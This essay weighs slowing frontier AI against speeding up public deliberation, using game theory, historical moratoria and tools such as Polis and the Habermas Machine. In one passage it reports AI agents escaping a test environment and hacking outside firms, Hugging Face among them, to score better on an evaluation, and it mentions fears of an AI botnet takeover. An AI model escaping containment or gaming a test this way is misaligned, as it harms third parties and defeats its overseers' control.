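# Slowing AI or speeding up public deliberation: which asks more coordination, and which fails worse when half-adopted

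## The two strategies and how to compare what they require

AI systems gain new abilities within months, while legislatures usually take years to make laws about them. People who worry about that gap have proposed two broad remedies. One is to slow AI down so that governments and publics have time to decide what they want from it. The other is to speed up deliberation, with procedures and software that let people learn about a question, debate it and settle it sooner. A country could do both. Slowing AI requires competing companies and rival states to hold back together, while faster deliberation requires parliaments, ministries and agencies to adopt new procedures and act on the results.

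### How wide the gap is

A common measure of AI progress is the task horizon, which is the length of tasks, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes about half of the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, keeps the best-known record of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the horizon now doubles roughly every four months, down from about seven. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve hours. The measure is limited because few people would leave a system unsupervised on work it fails half of the time (though Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at 80% reliability), and because METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models.

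In the European Union's ordinary legislative procedure, the Parliament and the Council of member governments must agree on a proposal from the European Commission. In the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term, this took an average of 17 months for laws that passed at first reading and 39 months for those that needed a second (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). If the task horizon doubles every four months, it grows about nineteenfold in 17 months and more than eight-hundredfold in 39. The second figure is as much a reason to doubt that the trend can last that long as a reason for alarm. The averages cover laws on every subject and leave out the time before the proposal and the time before the law applies.

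In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this "mismatch in timescale" between AI and legislation "very painful". He grants that legislation is often slow for good reasons, since governments hold grave powers and should not use them hastily.

Legislatures can move quickly when they choose to. Figures in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) show that 118 of 415 files in the 2019–2024 term went through without a trilogue, the negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a text, compared with 28 of 401 in the previous term. Part of the rise came from heavier use of an urgent procedure, which saves time by leaving out a stage of argument. Advocates of faster deliberation want to keep the argument but shorten the time it takes.

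### What each strategy consists of

Slowing, or pacing, means deliberately reducing the rate at which the most capable AI systems improve. A pause is the extreme case, in which improvement stops for a time. The best-known proposal for a pause is the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, which asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 30,000 signatories. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Both demands fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that build systems at or near the highest capability yet reached.

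A deliberative process is a structured procedure in which people learn about a question, exchange reasons and reach recommendations. Often the participants form a minipublic, a group of citizens chosen by lot to deliberate on behalf of everyone else, most familiarly as a citizens' assembly. Suppose a parliament must decide whether hospitals may act on an AI system's diagnosis without a doctor's check. Organisers draw a hundred citizens by lot, experts brief them, and software sorts thousands of comments from the wider public so the group can see by the next morning where people agree. The group reports in six weeks instead of six months, and the committee that writes the bill answers each recommendation in public. That last step is uptake, the extent to which an institution acts on the recommendations, and without it faster deliberation achieves very little.

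### Six questions about coordination

A strategy's coordination burden is what it needs from separate actors before it works. It has six parts: who must act, whether each actor's benefit depends on the others, what each gains by defecting (breaking or evading the arrangement while others keep it), what someone must verify, how long the arrangement must hold, and who can block it.

According to Anthropic, a meaningful pause requires several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. The number depends on which developers count as near the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, had six members when *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) listed them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six are American, so a worldwide slowdown would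 need a different list of companies, backed by governments. Faster deliberation has no such minimum, because one parliament can start by itself.

It can also benefit by itself. If the parliament in the hospital example reaches a better decision, its citizens are better off whether or not the country next door does the same. A developer that stops alone gets much less for its trouble. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors pressed ahead, according to Fortune (2026). This is a convenient belief for a company that would rather not stop. Still, the reasoning behind it does not depend on who offers it: a lone pause changes who the front-runner is, and the front goes on moving. ("Wouldn't help anyone" is too strong all the same, because a lone pause by the leader could buy some time if the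 others were far enough behind.)

Defectors have more to gain from breaking a pause in AI training than from ignoring public deliberation. Whoever continues training while the rest pause could take the lead, and Anthropic calls the incentive to quietly continue "enormous". A ministry that ignores its citizens' assembly mostly gains convenience, since it stays free to decide as it likes. Ministries in other countries lose nothing as a result, so they have no reason to abandon their own assemblies in response.

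Slowing AI looks hardest when it comes to verification, which means checking that the parties do what they promised. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, as Anthropic points out, and they use general-purpose computers that companies also use for other things. An assembly's recommendations and the law that follows are usually public, so anyone can compare them. But outsiders cannot easily check whether the government would have passed the same law without the assembly, and a government can exploit this by convening assemblies only on questions it has already decided.

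Even proposals to slow AI differ in how long the arrangement must hold. The 2023 letter proposed six months. The 2025 statement sets conditions rather than an end date, and Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A citizens' assembly finishes when it reports. But if the systems it considered change every few months, its recommendations become outdated and somebody has to convene another assembly. The coordination then has to be repeated, though each round is smaller.

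The two strategies also differ in who can block them. Competition law is one obstacle to slowing, because companies that agree to hold back products may look to a regulator like a cartel restricting output. Felstead argues that even the possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers from cooperating on safety. Treaties can give more parties a veto. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, any one of forty-four named states can keep the treaty from entering into force by declining to ratify it. Faster deliberation has an apparent advantage, since a single refusal blocks only one institution's process, but that advantage is smaller because refusing is so easy. A minister can thank the citizens and do nothing, without having to break a promise or hide a data centre.

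### When defecting pays

Two simple games model how the second and third questions interact. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. In an assurance game, sometimes called a trust dilemma, each player does better by matching the other's choice, whether that is to cooperate or to defect.

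Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to superintelligence is an assurance game, and they give it illustrative payoffs. For either state they come to this:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If the other state holds back, a state earns 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If the other races, it earns 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Both holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If *p* is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back earns 10*p* on average and racing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice when *p* exceeds one ninth (about 11%). This arithmetic underlies Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification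 of such an agreement could be far from perfect and still work.

The conclusion depends on the numbers, and small changes to them matter. If mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold rises from one ninth to one half. If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 2, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing earns a state more even if it fully trusts the other to hold back.

Which numbers fit AI is the real dispute. Katzke and Futerman set the prize for racing alone so low because they think that a state racing to superintelligence would risk war with its rivals, loss of control over the system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. They borrow a premise from the people they criticise, namely that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Somebody who expects the next few models to bring ordinary commercial gains has no reason to accept the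 2, and for a company whose income depends on its next release, something like the 12 seems more plausible. (Roussel and colleagues find that either kind of game can arise between two states, depending largely on how costly they think losing control would be.)

The type of game matters because states handle them very differently. The economist Scott Barrett has studied this mostly in environmental treaties. Barrett (1999) observed that without a central authority, players in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma fail to achieve the collective good. His later work, *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation*, uses simple game models to show that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce agreements, but find it relatively easy to coordinate once each wants to do what the others are doing. Arguing against the Kyoto Protocol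 on greenhouse gases in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) wrote that a treaty has to keep its members from cheating and keep other states from staying out.

A treaty can sometimes change countries' incentives to cooperate. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply, once a quorum had signed, so each country had more reason to join as others joined. Kyoto bound only 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 free to benefit without cutting their own emissions. In a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009, *Book Review*) accepts this contrast and adds a point missing from Barrett's account, that ozone-depleting gases had cheap substitutes, unlike fossil fuels. Frontier AI looks closer to fossil fuels in this respect, because a developer that stops training can keep selling its existing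 models but has no cheap substitute for the next one.

### Weakest-link goals and additive goals

How much is left when one actor defects depends on how the separate contributions combine. Economists had usually assumed that they simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that there are other possibilities. If *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ are the individual contributions and *X* is the amount of the good that everybody gets, then:

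- under summation, *X* = *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ, and each contribution helps by itself;
- under the weakest-link rule, *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), and the smallest contribution sets the level for all;
- under the best-shot rule, *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), and only the largest contribution counts.

Barrett sorted global problems the same way. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link goal, because one country that still has the virus can undo the work of all the others. Protecting the ozone layer is additive, meaning that the result depends on the sum of countries' efforts. Only one country needs to build a system for deflecting an asteroid.

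Slowing AI resembles polio more than ozone. The frontier moves at the speed of the fastest developer, so the slowdown the world gets is the smallest one that any leading developer accepts. Faster deliberation is roughly additive, at least for decisions that each institution can make for itself. (It stops being additive when the question is whether to join a treaty that needs everyone.)

Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall from free riding is milder under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and worst under best-shot. Under the weakest-link rule, people who contribute too little reduce their own benefit too, and can't rely on other people's effort to make up the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found strong support for it. Hirshleifer also used the idea to explain why disasters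 bring out so much unselfish behaviour.

Hirshleifer's result is only partly encouraging for slowing AI. A person who neglects a link of the chain saves some effort but loses the protection, whereas a developer that breaks a pause loses the slowdown but may win the market. If developers want the slowdown more than the lead, they are in an assurance game and the result helps them. If they want the lead more, each has a motive to defect, and under the weakest-link rule a single defection ends the slowdown for everyone.

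### A worked example

Suppose a slowdown needs six developers, and each complies with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all six comply is 0.9⁶, or 53%. At 0.8 each, it is 26%. For a 90% chance of full compliance, each developer would need about a 98% chance of complying. Full compliance also becomes less likely the longer the slowdown lasts. If each developer has a 0.9 chance of complying in each year, the chance that all six comply for three years is 15%.

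Suppose also that each of ten institutions has a 50% chance of adopting a faster deliberative process, and a 30% chance of heeding it if adopted. Each institution then has a 15% chance of doing both. On average, 1.5 of the ten will do both, and there is an 80% chance that at least one will.

Every probability in the second case is far lower than in the first, but deliberation would probably still achieve something, because each institution that takes part adds some benefit even if the others don't. If deliberation also needed all ten institutions to adopt and heed the process, its chance of success would be about six in a billion. However, 1.5 institutions and a 53% chance of a slowdown can't be compared directly, so these figures don't show which is worth more. Better advice to one or two parliaments may change very little about how fast AI develops or who controls it.

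The example also assumes that the actors decide independently, which developers almost certainly would not. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did so too, and promises of this kind make each developer's decision depend on the others'. If six developers with a 0.9 chance each always made the same decision, the chance that all comply would be 0.9 instead of 0.53. But if one company left, the other five would no longer be bound by their promises.

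The actors also differ in importance. A legislature with authority over several frontier developers matters more than nine legislatures with authority over none, and a developer two years behind the leaders may defect without much effect on the frontier. This second possibility weakens the assumption that slowing is a strict weakest-link goal. If restraint by any five of the six developers were enough, the chance of success would rise from 53% to 89% at a compliance rate of 0.9, and from 26% to 66% at 0.8. Whether five are enough depends on which company is the sixth and how quickly it could catch up.

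## The case that slowing AI asks less

People who think slowing AI is the easier demand argue that few parties would have to agree. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, published in September 2026, the blogger Alberto Romero judged that the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others would struggle to catch them. A more cautious list adds Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) names the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, which he thinks are behind. That makes eight companies under two governments.

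Chips come from fewer companies still. Nvidia, AMD and Intel lead the market for AI chips, by Goldstein's account, and TSMC of Taiwan, with annual revenue of $165 billion, dominates manufacturing. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. So a government that can't persuade a developer to slow down might still limit what it can buy. Anthropic expects this to matter more with time, because once AI systems do most of the research, the supply of computing power alone would set the pace. (Restricting new chips does nothing about those already in data centres, so it would slow growth without stopping it.)

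### What exactly is the difficulty?

The argument that so small a group could simply agree owes much to Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In a December 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she complained that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it without looking closely. She listed valuable technologies that societies had held back anyway, including human cloning. She also wrote out the payoffs for a race whose winner dies along with everyone else. Nobody gains by running in such a race, so it poses no dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give racing alone a low payoff for a similar reason.

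In *An easy coordination problem?* (7 April 2026), Grace returns to the question and points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, and that all four are rich, powerful and clever. If they talked and decided they wanted a mutual pause, she thinks they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out the verification and policing. One of those people is China's leader, and she considers why they might fail to persuade him. Perhaps none of the four has his phone number, he won't talk to them, he is beyond reason, or they have nothing he wants. She plainly finds none of these obstacles convincing.

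The post is a page of rhetorical questions, and Grace offers no evidence that the answers favour her. But anyone who calls coordination impossible should still be able to name the step at which it fails. Events since April suggest that it could fail because the lab leaders don't all want a pause. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress on 12 September, and that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace. Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed the direction, and the four had no trouble reaching each other. Yet in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", so at least one of the four doesn't want the mutual pause that Grace assumes they all want.

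The case for a milder slowdown still holds, because it rests on a loss that everyone would share. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment in July 2026 and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would hurt Chinese companies and Anthropic's competitors as much as anyone. If they all believe it could happen, each has its own reason to want the others to slow down and to accept the same limit itself.

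Not everyone believes this. The Internet Governance Project (2026), an internet policy group at Georgia Tech, disputes that self-improving AI would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. A developer can also believe it about its competitors but think its own safeguards are good enough.

### What the developers have asked for

The best evidence that people inside the industry want a way to slow down is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on 28 July. Its signatories, all employees of frontier developers, write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". On the first day 1,134 people signed, according to The Next Web (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and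 the total passed 1,200 the next day. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz supporting the letter, reproduces an outsider's tally of who signed. By that tally, which takes its headcounts from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff signed. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies, but Musk's company was conspicuously missing.

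The letter contains no request to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one, as The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter is therefore good evidence that developers' staff want the option to slow AI down, but weak evidence about when they would use it.

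The statement may still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed it because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. In an assurance game, such common knowledge can lead the players to cooperate.

Amodei's September essay has a more definite plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks an extra year or two now, spent on making systems do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. He is asking for slower improvement and says explicitly that training would continue. The plan has three steps:

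1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support because of antitrust law, which treats an agreed pause differently from one that each company chooses for itself, as an article in Lawfare explains.
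3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Each step needs more parties than the one before, though Amodei doesn't insist on the order. Embedded evaluators need only one willing company. Anthropic committed to them on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, which is some evidence that the leading developers' decisions are correlated. Evaluators make it possible to check a later promise to slow down, but they don't slow anything down themselves, and how much they can check depends on what they get to see. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in without giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property.

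The leaders also may not have endorsed the same thing. Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei worries most about AI that helps build the next AI, and a company can use a model for that without releasing it.

### The biologists who stopped

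Small scientific communities have paused risky work before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that matched the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976.

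This is about as cheap as coordination gets. Eleven people wrote a letter, and the field complied without a treaty or inspectors.

The biologists gave up much less than AI developers would, though. They postponed a few types of experiment for about seven months and carried on with everything else, whereas a frontier developer that slows down holds back its main product. Most of the biologists worked at universities on public grants, so a funding body could make their agreement a condition of funding. There was also hardly any biotechnology industry to object.

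Asilomar is even less encouraging about rival states. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme that went on to use genetic engineering. Western governments began to learn its scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. The moratorium worked among researchers who published their work, but it had no means of reaching secret programmes like this one.

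The conference also left out the public. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents looked into it. The panel let the research go ahead with extra safeguards.

### Why faster deliberation may ask for more

Advocates of slowing AI can argue that speeding up public deliberation involves more actors. AI affects defence, health, employment, schools and elections, and every country has separate ministries, agencies and committees for each. All of them would have to adopt new procedures and then heed the results. Compliance would also be harder to enforce, because nobody can order a parliament to listen to its citizens' assembly in the way a government can order a developer to stop and fine it for refusing.

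The earlier example, in which 1.5 out of ten institutions adopt a faster process and act on it, looks less reassuring from this side of the argument. Suppose a regional health authority does so but the US Congress doesn't. Patients in that region may get better decisions about AI diagnosis, but the next frontier model still arrives on the day it would have anyway.

Some legislators seem to share the worry about speed. In September 2026 the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter calling on all frontier laboratories to jointly negotiate and set up a pacing framework that third parties can verify. The letter says that the technology is likely to advance faster than government can act, but that the framework is no replacement for public action. Amodei also writes that because laws take time, companies should voluntarily set standards together in the meantime (quoted in The Indian Express,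 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

I'd be wary of the comparison of numbers, however.

The count of who must coordinate includes every institution that might deliberate better, but only the most important AI developers. The institutions that matter most for the pace of frontier AI are the US and Chinese governments, and a slowdown needs both of them too.

### China, Washington and who sets the pace

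Goldstein names five barriers to slowing AI. Four come from Anthropic's own report: training runs are easy to hide, arms-control regimes took decades to build, verification would have to cover every serious developer in the world, and chip designers and manufacturers would have to take part. He adds that China is unlikely to join, a barrier he says Anthropic left out. He thinks Beijing is interested in safeguards mostly as a way to reduce the American lead. Even so, he concludes that a collective effort may be imperative.

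Designers of draft treaties have proposed ways to check compliance. Advocates of a slowdown see chips as a way to enforce it, while Goldstein sees more parties to persuade. Both are right, since TSMC would have to cooperate but is only one company. Dean Ball of OpenAI argues that a slowdown would need only the United States and China to begin with. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions before China agrees to anything. That argument holds only while the lead lasts, and Axios reported in July that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were closing the gap.

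Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while asking it to cooperate, and these aims conflict. According to Romero, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Donald Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". A deal is simpler to negotiate when only two governments need persuading, but either can refuse it.

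The Internet Governance Project says a moratorium would need the cooperation of every government and every firm in the computer industry. That overstates what a limit on frontier systems would need, since most firms could not build them anyway. Its second objection, which is harder to answer, comes from its past work promoting an international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. The group found that people knew what needed doing but could not get rival states to commit to it.

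The few decision-makers are also not entirely free to decide. Grace's four could easily agree among themselves, but their shareholders would not be part of that agreement. Axios put the share of the US stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40%. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

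In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) likes the idea of slowing AI but objects to letting the industry run it. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and would benefit from all the proposals. He argues that embedded supervisors are effective in banks because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that government backing, he expects oversight closer to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He also expects that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for the staff's jobs.

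Amodei's November essay partly addresses this. He asks Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and suggests that government should be able to block training or releases. He also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. These proposals answer Karpf's point about enforcement better than they answer David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council. Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture", since large developers can absorb the fixed costs and small ones can't.

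The claim that slowing AI needs only a few people is weaker now that Amodei says only law can ensure universal compliance. That makes the plan depend on a legislature, the kind of institution that his side of the argument considers too slow and too hard to persuade. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks after his first essay, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed no new law.

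## The case that faster deliberation asks less

A parliament that wants considered advice from its citizens needs a budget, some organisers and a random sample of the population. It can start and benefit without the consent of rival countries, so it doesn't need to send inspectors abroad.

Aviv Ovadya, who has advised OpenAI on its grants for democratic experiments, extends this argument to companies. In *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023), he suggests that a developer such as OpenAI or Google could convene a representative deliberation every quarter and use the results to update the written principles its AI systems follow. A specialist organisation would run the deliberations, so they would be more independent of the company, and the company would not need to learn how to run them.

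Meta has tried something similar. In *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI* (2023), the political theorist Hélène Landemore describes how 6,000 of its users from 32 countries spent several days in December 2022 discussing bullying in virtual reality. They spoke in 19 languages, and AI managed the speaking times. But a company that starts such a project alone can also drop it without anyone else's agreement. For example, a pilot that Ovadya worked on with Twitter stalled when the platform changed hands in 2022.

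Local governments can act alone too. In a speech summarised in DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz argues that they often succeed where global efforts stall, because they can test a rule, see what happens and change it. She cites more than 150 documented examples of local AI governance, from assessments of city algorithms to residents' advice on AI in local services.

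Advocates also argue that a country would lose little by speeding up deliberation if AI progress then stalled. Ovadya notes that better collective decisions would help with other urgent problems, so a country that prepared for an AI boom that never came would still have better procedures. The effort is also modest. Participants often give forty hours or more, so an assembly of a hundred takes about 4,000 hours, roughly what two full-time employees work in a year. Organisers, experts and childcare add to this, but a developer that held back its main product unnecessarily would lose far more.

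### Defence without central agreement

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes a parallel argument about technology in *d/acc* (2025). He wants people to speed up the technologies that make defence easier than attack, provided they don't hand more power to central authorities. His examples include air filters, secure software and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions. People who adopt these are safer straight away, without anyone having to sign a treaty first.

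By contrast, Buterin thinks that outside a totalitarian world "not advancing is unstable", because whoever finds a deniable way to keep developing the technology gets ahead. He allows that restraint can work for a time, and cites nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far.

Deliberation fits this argument only loosely. Buterin says Polis, a program for mapping opinion, helps communities reach good judgements, but he treats such tools as related to defensive technology but distinct from it. Unlike an air filter, which works without a minister's agreement, an assembly's advice has no effect until somebody acts on it.

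Buterin also considers slowing AI directly. The criticism he found most compelling was that superintelligence might be only a few years away, too soon for defences to mature. If he became convinced that legal liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them each week. This would require the kind of central agreement his other proposals avoid, though he calls it a stopgap. He expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

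### How opinion mapping works

In an ordinary public consultation, people send in long submissions and officials spend months reading them. Polis replaces the submissions with votes on short statements. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and the economist Glen Weyl make the broader case for software of this kind, which helps people cooperate across their differences, in their book *Plurality*. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, explains how a Polis conversation runs:

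1. The convener sets a topic, writes some opening statements (typically about 23) and invites people to take part.
2. Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Participants can also add statements of their own, which the convener may screen.
3. The software records the votes in a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together, then sorts them into between two and five groups.
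4. It reports which statements divide the groups and which ones have support in all of them.

Developers call statements with support in all groups "group informed consensus". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) defines these as opinions with a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any given group. Suppose one group has 80 people and the other has 20. In an ordinary poll, a statement that everyone in the larger group supports and everyone in the smaller group rejects would get 80% approval and beat a statement that 70% of each group supports. Polis would instead put forward the statement with 70% support in each group.

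The method is quick because nobody has to read thousands of letters and participants don't have to be free at the same time. Gelauff collected the votes from 119 conversations, and the median one ran for 11 days with 332 participants. But voting on statements involves little discussion, so in the Taiwanese project that *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) covers, moderators followed the online voting with a meeting where they invited people from different opinion groups to explain their reasoning.

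The software also affects the result. Polis decides which statement to show next by giving each one a weight. If *A* people have agreed with a statement, *P* have passed and *S* have responded in all, then

priority = [(1 − *p*)(*E* + 1) *a* (1 + 8 · 2^(−*S*/5))]²

where *a* = (*A* + 1)/(*S* + 2), *p* = (*P* + 1)/(*S* + 2), and *E* measures how strongly the statement separates the groups. The last factor gives new statements a boost that fades as votes arrive. For two statements with equal *E* and ten votes each, one that everybody liked has 121 times the weight of one that everybody rejected. Participants are therefore more likely to see statements that others already agree with, which could make a public look more harmonious than it is. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, so the same software would have treated the same statements differently depending on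 the date.

Even the number of groups Polis finds can depend on the order in which votes arrive, because it starts each calculation from the result of the previous one. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone in 112 conversations and got the same number as Polis in only 70. He doesn't claim that his numbers are better, but a minister who hears that the public has split into two camps should know that a different calculation might have found three.

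### How AI mediation works

Unlike opinion mapping, which finds statements that people already support, AI mediation writes new ones. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, tested it on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

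People deliberate in groups of about five without talking to one another. Each spends five minutes writing a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model uses these paragraphs to draft many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses those predictions to run a simulated election. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The first model revises it in response, and the participants rank the new versions, then choose between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

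To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, made one member of each the mediator, and offered that person a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show whether the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

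Deliberation with the machine also narrowed disagreement a little. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, as it would if four people in a hundred switched to the larger side. It didn't change when people only read one another's opinions. However, opinions converged in a similar way when the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may explain the effect more than the AI does.

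The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population, in three weekly one-hour sessions. Agreement rose again. But the assembly heard no expert testimony, which is a large part of why ordinary assemblies are slow and why they deserve trust.

Critics also question whether deliberation should aim at consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never wanted it to, and that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to argue for themselves. The 2024 team replies that people can endorse a statement because it fairly records how they disagree.

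### What later tests found

More recent experiments have tested AI as a facilitator that joins a live discussion to improve it. They often use a "hidden profile" task, in which group members each hold different facts and can find the right answer only by pooling them.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay (2025) put 1,475 people into 281 groups and asked each group to choose a city for a sporting event. Groups had no facilitator, a single reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or an AI facilitator (GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024). The AI got the least active members to contribute more, and groups shared more information as a result. But neither the AI nor the human facilitator had a significant effect on the final choice.

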